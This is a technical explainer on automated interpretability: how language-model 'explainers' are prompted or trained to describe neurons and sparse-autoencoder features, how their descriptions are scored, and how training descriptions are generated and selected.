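# Training specialized explainer models to describe neurons and features in neural networks

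## What an explainer model is and how its descriptions are scored

An explainer model is a language model that writes a short description, in ordinary language, of what one internal part of another neural network responds to. The network being described is called the subject model. The part might be a neuron that becomes active on technical terms from reinforcement learning, or on place names around Puget Sound. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, use these descriptions as an index to find the parts that deal with some topic. They can then watch those parts while the network runs, or switch them off.

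Explainers can be trained for the task or prompted to do it. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), a team from MIT, Northeastern University and Allegheny College took about 20,000 units from seven vision networks and had three people per unit describe the image regions that activated it most. They then trained a captioning model on the resulting 60,000 descriptions. The resulting system, MILAN, generalized in part to networks outside its training data. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 without training it for the task. They gave it a few text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 XL, asked for a short description of the pattern, and repeated this for all 307,200 neurons. A general model that works from instructions and examples, as GPT-4 did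 here, is a prompted explainer.

A trained explainer is a model, or a small module attached to one, trained to describe units such as neurons or features. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, trained an 8-billion-parameter explainer. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained explainers that read no example texts and work from the unit's own vector instead.

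### Neurons, vectors and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector carries many pieces of information at once, so researchers usually describe a narrower unit that gives one number per token.

The most obvious such unit is the neuron. Each layer contains a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the entries between the two matrix multiplications. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Meta model that Choi and colleagues studied, has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or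 458,752 in all. Its neurons can take negative values, so Choi and colleagues describe both the negative and positive ends of each one. For example, one neuron is strongly negative on Puget Sound, Portland and Kent, Washington, and strongly positive on phrases like "the east coast".

Many neurons are much messier than that. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text, a property with the name polysemanticity, and then no short description fits it. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find cleaner units. It is a second network that rewrites one of the subject model's internal vectors as a sum of a few learned directions out of a very large stock. For a residual-stream vector $x$, the basic version in Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is

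$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder, which turns $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, with ReLU setting every negative entry to zero. The decoder on the right computes $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$, from $z$. The autoencoder learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ by minimizing a loss that adds the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ to a penalty on the size of $z$. The penalty pushes almost all of $z$ to zero on any one token.

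Each entry of $z$ is an SAE feature, with an activation value on every token. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation. An explainer can therefore work from either the texts on which the feature fires or its decoder direction.

### The prompted pipeline on one unit

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source version of the standard pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. To describe one SAE feature, they ran the subject model over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded the feature's activation on every token. They then collected short excerpts on which the feature was active, called exemplars, including "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and "a return of responsibility". They put 40 exemplars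 of 32 tokens each into a prompt for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with markers around the active tokens and the activation strengths after each excerpt, and asked for a concise description of the common pattern. The answer began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also mentioned returns and reversals. Finally, they gave a scorer model this description and other excerpts, and asked which of those excerpts would activate the feature.

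OpenAI's original version had the same basic structure but a clumsier prompt. It used 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, took the five on which the neuron peaked highest, and listed every token beside its activation. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, found that this format used 2,338 tokens per neuron. Their simplest alternative used 959 and gave the plain excerpt followed by a list of its strongly activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it also raised the average simulation score (defined below) from 0.17 to 0.21. With GPT-4, the format made no significant difference to the score.

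The choice of exemplars also affects the quality of the description. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from the strongest activations were concise and specific but failed on texts that activate the feature more weakly, while excerpts from the whole activation range sometimes led to descriptions too vague to be useful. Some features also have few or no exemplars. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 30% of features fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens and 15% never fired. A corpus closer to the SAE's training data cut those shares to 15% and 1%, so much of the shortage of exemplars came from the choice of text.

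### Three ways to score a description

Researchers use scores to grade descriptions, pick training examples, and reward an explainer during training. The explainer can therefore learn to write descriptions with flaws that the score doesn't detect.

Bills and colleagues introduced the simulation score. A language model, called the simulator, uses the description to predict the unit's activation on each token of an excerpt, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations.

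The detection score measures how well a judge model can use a description to tell which excerpts activate the unit. The judge reads the description and a mix of activating and non-activating excerpts, and decides for each whether the unit is active. It does not have to find the exact token, so the task is easier than simulation and takes less compute.

The generation score tests whether text written from a description activates the feature. In the version He and colleagues use, a language model writes ten new sentences from the description alone, and a sentence succeeds if the feature's activation anywhere in it exceeds half of the feature's recorded maximum. The score is the share of sentences that succeed. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) presents this kind of test as a complement to prediction-based scores.

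A simulation score is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a unit's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 9, 0 and 7, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 5 and 5. The real values average 3.2 and the predictions average 4. Subtract each average from its own series, multiply the two differences token by token, and add:

$$(-3.2)(-4) + (-3.2)(-4) + (5.8)(6) + (-3.2)(1) + (3.8)(1) = 61.$$

The squared differences from the mean add up to 78.8 for the real activations and 70 for the predictions, so the correlation is $61/\sqrt{78.8 \times 70} \approx 0.82$. The score falls short of 1 mostly because the simulator predicted 5 for the fourth token, where the unit did not activate. If it had predicted 0 there, the score would be 0.97. Doubling every prediction would leave the score at 0.82, because correlation does not depend on scale.

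A score of 0.82 would be unusual for a real neuron. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, roughly 0.3%, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Low scores could come from poor descriptions, neurons that have no short description, or a poor simulator. Feldhus and Kopf consider reliance on the simulator a general weakness of the method, since a high score may reflect the simulator's own pattern-matching as much as the quality of the description. Human ratings offer some reassurance. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions against example texts, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores, so both kinds of score agree fairly well with human ratings but are far from interchangeable with them.

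All three scores also cover only what activates a unit, not how the unit affects the subject model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple pattern in the texts that activate it. Bills and colleagues did have a test for effects, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output shifts. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that this test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation as a proxy.

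### Too broad and too narrow

During the GPT-2 work, Leo Gao found a neuron that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" sounds reasonable, and Gao and colleagues report that it gets a high simulation score, but the neuron doesn't fire on most uses of the word. The example has since become standard, and EleutherAI, an open research group, uses a close variant to distinguish descriptions that are too broad, like "stop" anywhere, from those that are too narrow, like "stop" only after "don't".

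Suppose 100 passages contain "stop", and the unit fires on 20 of them, 12 after "don't" and 8 after "can't". The broad description picks out all 100, so its recall (the share of real activations it catches) is 100%, but its precision (the share of its picks that are right) is 20%. The narrow description picks out just the 12 passages with "don't", so its precision is 100% and its recall is 60%.

The simulation score barely penalizes the broad description's error because of how the test excerpts are chosen. Choi and colleagues score each description on the 20 held-out excerpts that activate the unit most, plus 5 random ones. In the top 20, every "stop" on which the unit fires follows a negation, and the random 5 will rarely contain the word. A simulator given the description "the word stop" therefore makes almost no mistakes. Detection misses the same error when the non-activating excerpts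 are drawn at random. EleutherAI tried taking these excerpts from features with similar decoder directions, which makes them much harder to tell apart, but its method did not fully account for features that fire together, and it reported the results only in an appendix. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow, because larger SAEs have rarer and more specific features.

Generation is much better at catching descriptions that are too broad. Given the description "stop", a model will soon write a sentence about a bus stop, which won't activate the unit. He et al. give a real example, a Llama feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 had described it as "third-person singular present-tense verbs", but a test sentence written from that description, about an analyst who checks figures and signs a report, produced an activation of zero. Generation can miss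 descriptions that are too narrow. If the description were only "don't stop", ten sentences containing that phrase would all activate the unit, and the score would be perfect even though the description omitted "can't stop".

MILAN discouraged vague descriptions by choosing, for a unit with exemplars $E$, the description $d$ with the highest value of $\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$. The subtracted term penalises phrases that people use for any unit. The designers set its weight $\lambda$ to 0.2 because a full penalty produced garbled English. OpenAI's pipeline had no equivalent term and relied on the score to expose bad descriptions, which it did imperfectly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each GPT-4 description as a claim that the neuron fires on all the strings that fit the description and on no others. It found that even the most confident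 descriptions had high error rates.

### Why train an explainer at all

The usual reason for training a specialized explainer is scale. The SAEs that Meng and colleagues work with have about 262,000 features each, and each SAE covers a single layer of a single model. With a prompted explainer, every new SAE requires another pass over the corpus, another search for exemplars and another model call per feature.

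The cost of describing features depends on the explainer and on whether the descriptions are scored. Paulo and colleagues estimate that one description per feature from Llama 70B costs $200 per million features, or about $50 for an SAE with 262,000 features, which is too little to justify training a model. At EleutherAI's prices from July 2024, descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3,400 per million features. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection scoring with the same model costs $5,500 per 100,000 features, or more than $14,000 for an SAE of that size. Choi and colleagues sampled 25 candidate descriptions per unit and kept the one with the highest simulation score (best-of-k). Even with small fine-tuned models, this cost about $0.046 per neuron, or some $21,000 for all of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The case for training therefore rests on the cost of good, tested descriptions, since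 a small model that writes one of similar quality at the first attempt saves most of that money.

An explainer that works from the decoder direction also avoids the pass over the corpus, and it can describe features that never fire in the sample. Meng and colleagues argue that descriptions written from exemplars may be worse too, because they record what the excerpts have in common, which may differ from what the feature represents. This argument is weaker than the one about compute, because they train their own explainer on descriptions that other models wrote from exemplars.

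## How much a more capable explainer improves descriptions

Before training an explainer, a researcher can prompt a more capable one, which usually improves the descriptions. Replacing a very small or cheap explainer with a strong one improves them greatly on most of the layers that researchers have tested. Among models that are already competent, the gains are small, and changing the prompt or the example texts often helps as much for less money.

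### OpenAI's 2023 experiments

In the GPT-2 project, Bills and colleagues ran separate experiments on the size of the subject model, the explainer and the simulator. The average simulation score rose with the explainer's capability, and GPT-4 scored highest among those tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those contractors wrote as a human baseline. Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement from larger explainers as slow.

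Larger simulators also did better, but none predicted activations from a description as well as people did. Some descriptions may therefore have scored lower than they would have if people had made the predictions. Scores fell steeply as the subject model grew, and this effect was larger than that of the explainer or the simulator.

Two other results from the project suggest that the explainer was only part of the problem. First, scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples to its own description and then revised it after seeing the neuron's activations on them, so the same model did better with better evidence. Second, Bills and colleagues found that some directions in a layer's activations were easier to describe than single neurons. They started with a random direction, had the pipeline describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulator's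 predictions, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The 0.718 is probably inflated because the procedure optimizes the same score that it reports, but a gap this large means that many neurons scored badly because no short description fits them, which a better explainer cannot fix.

### From a 1-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o

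Later researchers repeated the comparison on SAE features. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the explainers that Paulo and colleagues tried, and they add a comparison of six explainers of their own. They use four scores. Clarity compares texts that a model writes from the description with random texts from a corpus. If a written text activates the unit more strongly than a random one in a share $p$ of all pairings, then

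$$\text{clarity} = |2p - 1|,$$

so 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. For the next two scores, a judge model reads natural texts and rates whether each expresses the described concept. Responsiveness applies the same formula to the texts that express it and those that don't. Purity is the average precision, which falls when unrelated texts also activate the unit strongly. Faithfulness measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the subject model write more about the concept.

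The experiments used 1,000 randomly chosen features from one layer, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Llama-3.2-1B was a very poor explainer, with a clarity of 0.39 and a purity of 0.35, and often failed to answer in the required format. The 3B version reached 0.51 and 0.61. After that the curve is fairly flat:

- Llama-3.1-8B had a clarity of 0.50 and a purity of 0.66.
- Llama-3.3-70B had 0.54 and 0.70.
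- GPT-4o mini had 0.58 and 0.70.
- GPT-4o had 0.61 and 0.73.

Going from an 8B model to GPT-4o raises clarity from 0.50 to 0.61, which means that texts written from the description beat random texts in about 80% of pairings ($p$) instead of 75%. That is a real improvement, but it does not obviously justify a much higher price. In 2024, descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 17 times as much as those from Llama 70B.

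Faithfulness hardly depended on the explainer, and was 0.17 for both Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o. This makes sense because all six explainers read only texts that activate the unit. Those texts contain little information about what the unit does to the output, and a stronger model can't make up for what is missing. In a separate test, a crude method that lists the words a feature directly promotes in the output scored 0.29 for faithfulness, while descriptions from example texts scored 0.21.

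Puri and colleagues also varied the rest of the pipeline, so we can compare the price of a better explainer with the alternatives. All rows below are for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B except the first two, which come from the comparison of explainers.

| Change | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o as explainer | 0.50 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o as explainer | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
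| No worked examples in the prompt to 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| 5 activating texts per feature to 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| Markers around active words to numerical activations | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| Neuronpedia's descriptions to the team's own prompts and data preparation | 0.43 → 0.57 | 0.60 → 0.69 |
| SAE with 16,000 features to one with 65,000 | 0.57 → 0.46 | 0.69 → 0.66 |

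Adding 20 worked examples to the prompt improved clarity more than replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o. Better prompts and cleaner data produced the largest gain in the table, measured against the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs features. That gain is somewhat inflated, since Puri and colleagues used their own scores to refine the prompts and tuned the method on this same layer. As the last row shows, moving to a larger SAE lowered clarity by as much as moving from an 8B explainer to GPT-4o raised it, which makes it hard to compare results across papers.

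### GPT-4o mini against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most recent direct comparison gives stronger models more credit. Neuronpedia's default descriptions come from GPT-4o mini, and the site can also produce descriptions with newer models. He and colleagues collected descriptions by GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 300 features in each of six layers, and scored them as baselines for their trained explainer. The generation scores, in percent, were:

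| Subject model and layer | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 |

On the two smaller subject models, both newer explainers beat GPT-4o mini by about 18 to 22 points. The benefit was much less clear on Gemma-2-27B, where GPT-5's descriptions did slightly worse than the defaults in layer 10 and both models gained less than 3 points in layer 22. Claude was ahead of GPT-5 everywhere, but mostly by too little to be meaningful. Significance tests by He and colleagues on 300 features had margins of error of about ±4 points, and the same GPT-5 descriptions for layer 15 of Llama scored 54.5 in their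 main comparison and 52.5 in those tests. Only the 9-point gap in layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B looks like a real advantage for Claude.

For the input score, a model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first group has the higher average activation. GPT-5's descriptions scored 5 to 21 points higher than GPT-4o mini's in all six layers. For the output score, the subject model writes three sets of texts, one while the experimenters amplify the described feature and two while they amplify random features. A judge then picks the set that fits the description, and guessing gives 33%. GPT-5 and Claude scored within about 2 points of GPT-4o mini in the earlier layer of each subject model and 4 to 7 points higher in the later layer. As with faithfulness, interpreting the activating texts better seems to help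 mainly with describing what activates a feature.

He and colleagues also tested the descriptions on people. Three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read a description and two texts on similar subjects, one that strongly activated the feature and one that did not activate it, and chose the text they thought would activate it. They were right on average 31.0 times out of 50 with the default descriptions, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 40.7 with Claude's. Guessing would give 25. This is useful evidence because no language model acted as judge, and because a description that is too broad may fit both texts and so not help annotators choose. With at most 150 judgments per explainer, the gap between GPT-5 and Claude could easily be chance, but the gap between the defaults and Claude is too big for that.

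Part of the improvement comes from more specific wording. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues took the 10% of feature pairs with the least similar decoder directions and counted how often the two descriptions were among the 10% most similar pairs of descriptions. This happened for 15.9% of the pairs with the default descriptions and 6.7% with Claude's. Chance would give 10%, so the defaults did worse than chance. A typical default was "Technical terms related to web development and design", which could fit hundreds of features.

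The comparison does not isolate the effect of the explainer, however, because the three sets of descriptions in the table may also differ in their prompts or exemplars. He and colleagues obtained all the descriptions through Neuronpedia's API and do not report which prompt or exemplars produced each set. The sets could have shared a prompt, since Neuronpedia lets different models use the same one. For example, recent descriptions made with its *oai_token-act-pair* prompt type, which uses OpenAI's original format of tokens paired with activations, include some by GPT-4o and some by GPT-4 Turbo.

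GPT-5 failed to improve on the default descriptions for Gemma-2-27B, which probably came from a different prompt, or even a different model, than the defaults for the other two subject models. He and colleagues' trained explainer learned its phrasing from the default descriptions. In their sample of its output, all six descriptions for Gemma-2-27B begin "The neuron fires on", while none of the eleven for the other two models do. GPT-5's weak result on Gemma-2-27B may therefore reflect a better baseline as well as harder features.

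### The limits of the scorer

Even with identical prompts, the score of a very good explainer depends on the model that reads its descriptions. Suppose that a description, if a judge follows it faithfully, gives the right answer on a share $d$ of the test excerpts. Suppose also that the judge follows it faithfully on a share $q$ of excerpts and gives the opposite answer on the rest. The measured accuracy is then

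$$dq + (1-d)(1-q).$$

When the judge is right with probability $q = 0.8$, descriptions that should score 0.95 and 0.80 instead score 0.77 and 0.68. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, and even a perfect description scores only 0.80. In general the gap shrinks by a factor of $2q - 1$, so a mediocre judge makes explainers look more alike than they are. Real judges make less regular errors, but the effect is the same.

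Puri and colleagues measured how often various judges agree with GPT-4o about whether a text expresses a concept. On texts that GPT-4o rated as clear examples, Llama-3.2-1B agreed 21% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 86% and Llama-3.3-70B 93%. GPT-4o mini agreed on only 79% of these texts, although it was the best of the five judges at recognizing texts without the concept, with 93% agreement. On texts that GPT-4o thought partially expressed the concept, every judge agreed less than half the time. These figures don't show whether GPT-4o was right. GPT-4o mini was the judge in the comparison of six explainers, so its errors may explain some of the leveling off in scores among the most capable ones. Paulo and colleagues also found that smaller scorers gave lower detection scores.

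Generation scores have a similar problem. He and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to write the test sentences for all three explainers. This is fair to the explainers, but a description that names a rare trigger is useful only if the model can produce that trigger.

Scorers can also favour particular kinds of description. An explainer and a scorer from the same model family may share habits of phrasing that make a vague description more useful to that scorer than to other readers. Bills et al. worried about an extreme case, in which explanations predict activations in a way that people cannot interpret, so they checked that people also preferred the higher-scoring explanations. The human test in He et al. serves the same purpose for newer models.

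Best-of-k selection also raises the score without any change in the explainer. Suppose the scores of a model's candidate descriptions for a feature follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 25 will then score on average about 0.2 higher than a single attempt. That could lift a cheap model above an expensive one that wrote only one description. Part of this gain would disappear on new excerpts, because the pipeline picks candidates that happened to do well on the test excerpts. A fair comparison of explainers therefore needs the same number of candidates for each, and fresh excerpts for the final score.

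### Explainer choice next to other choices in the pipeline

How much does the choice of explainer matter compared with all the other choices? The most systematic attempt to answer this comes from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They described SAE features from two subject models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 active features each. They then changed one thing at a time:

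- the corpus that supplied the texts (four options)
- the random draw of 10 activating texts from the top 100 (five draws)
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases)
- the type of SAE (three types)

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. The four scores were simulation, detection, purity and fuzzing. In fuzzing, a judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places.

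The explainer accounted for 5% to 11% of the variance due to the five factors, depending on the score and the subject model. These shares exclude differences between features. Which texts were sampled accounted for about half of the variance in simulation scores and more than 60% in purity. The corpus accounted for the most variance in detection scores, at 60% on Pythia and 46% on Apertus. Fuzzing scores were unreliable in every condition, and on Apertus paraphrasing accounted for more than half of their variance.

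The explainer's 5% to 11% share comes from comparing Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, so it does not measure how much capability contributes to description quality in general. Both are small, efficient models of similar ability, and van der Ben and colleagues chose them partly for that reason. A study that included Llama-3.2-1B and GPT-5 would surely give the explainer a larger share. The choice between two similar explainers matters little on average. Mean simulation scores were 0.74 for Gemini Flash and 0.75 for GPT-4o mini on Pythia, and 0.67 and 0.71 on Apertus. There is no sign here that Gemini Flash favoured its own descriptions when it acted as scorer.

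The average scores were nearly the same, but the rankings of individual features were less stable. On Pythia, only four features were in the top ten by simulation score under both explainers, and on Apertus only three (both counts are calculated from the reported overlap). Someone choosing the best-described features for further study would therefore get a different list after changing the explainer.

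The figure for random draws needs more caution. One Pythia feature got the description "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions" in three of the five draws, but its simulation scores in those draws were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the test texts are the source of the noise, which is reasonable for a single feature. But if the random draws were independent, such noise should mostly cancel out in an average over 150 or more features, and it didn't. The mean simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. The third draw was best and the fifth worst on both models, even though the models are unrelated. The draws seem to have differed systematically, perhaps because each one picked the same positions in the ranked list for every feature.

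The simulation prompt may add to the problem. The score is supposed to compare predictions for each token, but the published prompt asks the scorer for one number per text. A correlation over a few texts that all activate the feature strongly would vary widely. The 50% share for the draw may therefore reflect this set-up more than simulation scores in general.

Still, the size of these swings matters when deciding whether to pay for a stronger explainer. If each explainer reads its own random sample of texts and is scored on another, sampling alone could easily produce a difference of 0.1 or 0.2. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest an easy check, which is to repeat the scoring over several draws and compute the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features. If this share is below 0.5, they advise against reading much into the scores. The safest way to compare two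 explainers is to give both the same features, exemplars and number of attempts, then compare their scores feature by feature on the same held-out texts.

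## Producing and selecting the descriptions to train on

Training an explainer requires thousands of neurons or features paired with descriptions. People wrote the descriptions used to train MILAN, but more recent explainers of language models have mostly learned from descriptions written by other models. Researchers either generate several candidate descriptions for each neuron or feature and keep the one that scores best, or download the descriptions that Neuronpedia already publishes. The downloads are free, but when one team checked 200 of them by hand, only 23 accurately described a coherent pattern.

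### Collecting the exemplars

Choi and colleagues wanted to capture as many behaviors as possible in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta first trained on web text. They combined all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million chatbot conversations, with 10 billion tokens of web pages from FineWeb. They took the first 95 tokens of each conversation and random 65-token stretches of the web pages. They put the 30-token header of a Llama chat in front of each web stretch, so that the text was formatted as a user's message.

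The sequences were divided into three equal parts. The explainer read exemplars from the training part, exemplars from the validation part were used to choose among the candidate descriptions, and the test part was used to check those choices.

Each neuron has two sets of exemplars, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative. This is because a Llama neuron multiplies two functions of its input:

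$$\phi = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z).$$

Here $z$ is the vector that enters the feed-forward block, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can have large activations of either sign. Each of the 458,752 neurons needs two descriptions, one for positive activations and one for negative, for a total of 917,504. An SAE feature with a ReLU encoder needs only one because its activation is never negative.

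### Generating varied candidates

The first explainer in the pipeline was GPT-4o mini without any training for the task. Its prompt contained instructions, one worked example and 10 to 20 exemplars in plain text, with double curly brackets around the most active tokens. The pipeline chose these tokens using a quantile cut-off, which it adjusted so that at least three marked tokens appeared.

The brackets replaced OpenAI's list of tokens and activations, which Choi and colleagues thought was hard to read because the numbers break up the text. In a test on 2,000 neurons, the brackets led to higher simulation scores. That test favored them somewhat, since the simulator had been trained on descriptions that GPT-4o mini wrote from bracketed text, but they also led to higher scores on 100 neurons with a simulator that had no such training. *ADAG* (2026) uses the same brackets and also tells the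 explainer that a neuron's activation can depend only on earlier words, because the subject model reads from left to right. Otherwise, the explainer might attribute the activation to a later word.

The pipeline changed the prompt for each candidate to get varied descriptions. Each prompt had a new selection of exemplars and a new worked example, which came from a set of 19 puzzles with known answers that OpenAI had written for its GPT-2 project.

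Neuron 8883 in layer 31 (L31/N8883) shows why one attempt is often not enough. Its exemplars include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian answer about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. The topics have nothing in common, but every excerpt contains the letters "ab" or their Cyrillic equivalent: "ABLE", "наборов", "NOTABUG", "stabilito". GPT-4o mini wrote these five candidates for it:

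| Candidate description (some shortened) | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| "word fragments 'ab', 'stab', 'LAB', 'CAB', 'aty', 'НАБ', 'EB'" | 0.86 |
| "tokens with specific capitalized letters, especially 'A', 'B'" | 0.28 |
| "mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something" | 0.08 |
| "activation occurs on specific delimited terms" | 0.04 |
| "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" | 0.01 |

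Only one of the five is a good description. The one about "delimited terms" seems to describe the brackets in the prompt instead of the text. A description picked at random from these five scores 0.25 on average. The better of two averages 0.45, the best of three 0.61, and the best of all five scores 0.86. An explainer trained on a single randomly picked description would, in this case, have a four in five chance of learning from a bad one.

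### A simulator fast enough to rank the candidates

The pipeline keeps the candidate with the highest simulation score on the validation exemplars, which are the neuron's top 20 excerpts and 5 random ones. Scoring them all is difficult because 25 candidates for each of the two ends of every neuron add up to 22.9 million descriptions.

OpenAI's simulator was a prompted model that gave a probability to each of the numbers 0 to 10 for every token of an excerpt. Its prediction for a token was the probability-weighted average of those numbers. One version of the prompt produced the predictions for all tokens in a single pass, but Choi and colleagues still found it too slow, because only a large model could do the task from instructions alone and the prompt needed a separator and a placeholder for every token, which made it long. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which most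 commercial models do not provide.

They therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulator. Its input is the description followed by the excerpt, with no instructions or worked examples. At each token, it predicts how active the neuron is, as a whole number from 0 to 10, instead of predicting the next token as a language model normally does. For example, the description might be "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines for submissions or applications" and the excerpt "Submissions are due September 1st". The excerpt has eight tokens, so the model makes eight predictions, and the training loss compares them with the neuron's real activations after scaling and rounding. The reported total of 2,891 GPU-hours implies that scoring one candidate on all 25 excerpts took less than half a second on one A100 GPU.

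Training this simulator requires good descriptions, and finding good descriptions requires a simulator. Choi and colleagues got around this by training in two stages:

1. They took 2,000 random neurons, plus 109 whose candidate descriptions mentioned the special tokens that mark the parts of a chat. They paired each of the 25 validation excerpts for each end of a neuron with a random candidate description, which gave about 105,000 examples, and trained the first simulator on them.
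2. They took 2,000 new neurons and used the first simulator to rank their candidates. They then paired the best candidate with 5 of the 25 excerpts, which gave about 20,000 examples, and continued by fine-tuning a second simulator on these.

The second simulator chose the descriptions for the explainer's training set. The second stage is needed because random candidates are often wrong. For L31/N8883, four of the five candidates would pair strong activations with a description that has little to do with them, and a simulator trained on many such pairs would learn to rely less on the description. Training on the best candidates reduces this problem, although any candidate that the first simulator overrates becomes training data for the second.

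Choi and colleagues included the 109 extra neurons to address a problem with special tokens. The simulator and the subject model use the same tokenizer, so when a description named a special token, the simulator received the token itself. They added four substitute tokens to the vocabulary and used them in place of the special tokens.

The procedure also works for SAE features. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a simulator in the same way on Neuronpedia's public descriptions and excerpts from FineWeb. Transluce has released the simulator, which may have picked up some of the errors in those descriptions.

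### How many candidates to generate

Choi and colleagues plotted the average score of the best candidate against $k$, the number of candidates, for 2,000 neurons and untrained GPT-4o mini. The points followed a power law with a ceiling:

$$s(k) \approx a - b\,k^{-c},$$

where $a$ is the ceiling. The curve they fitted to values of $k$ up to 25 correctly predicted the scores from 26 to 50.

Sampling more candidate descriptions should give diminishing returns. Suppose the best description the explainer can produce for a unit scores $a$, and a random candidate scores within $\varepsilon$ of $a$ with probability $C\varepsilon^{\alpha}$. The chance that all $k$ independent candidates fall short by more than $\varepsilon$ is then about $e^{-kC\varepsilon^{\alpha}}$, so the typical shortfall shrinks in proportion to $k^{-1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 2, halving the remaining gap takes four times as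 many candidates. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few candidates, and no amount of sampling can exceed $a$, which depends on the explainer and on whether the unit has a short description.

Candidates are cheap enough that a training set can use a fairly large $k$. Across the full set of neurons, each candidate used an average of about 2,200 input tokens and 26 output tokens. Generation cost $15,951 and simulation cost $5,174, which is less than a tenth of a cent per candidate combined. For the first training set, Choi and colleagues took 2,000 neurons, generated 50 candidates for each end, and kept the best one, leaving 4,000 descriptions out of 200,000. At the same rates, this would have cost less than $200. They trained GPT-4o mini on these descriptions so that it would need fewer attempts, then used it to describe every neuron with $k = 25$. The descriptions of 8,000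 of those neurons became the training data for the 8-billion-parameter explainer.

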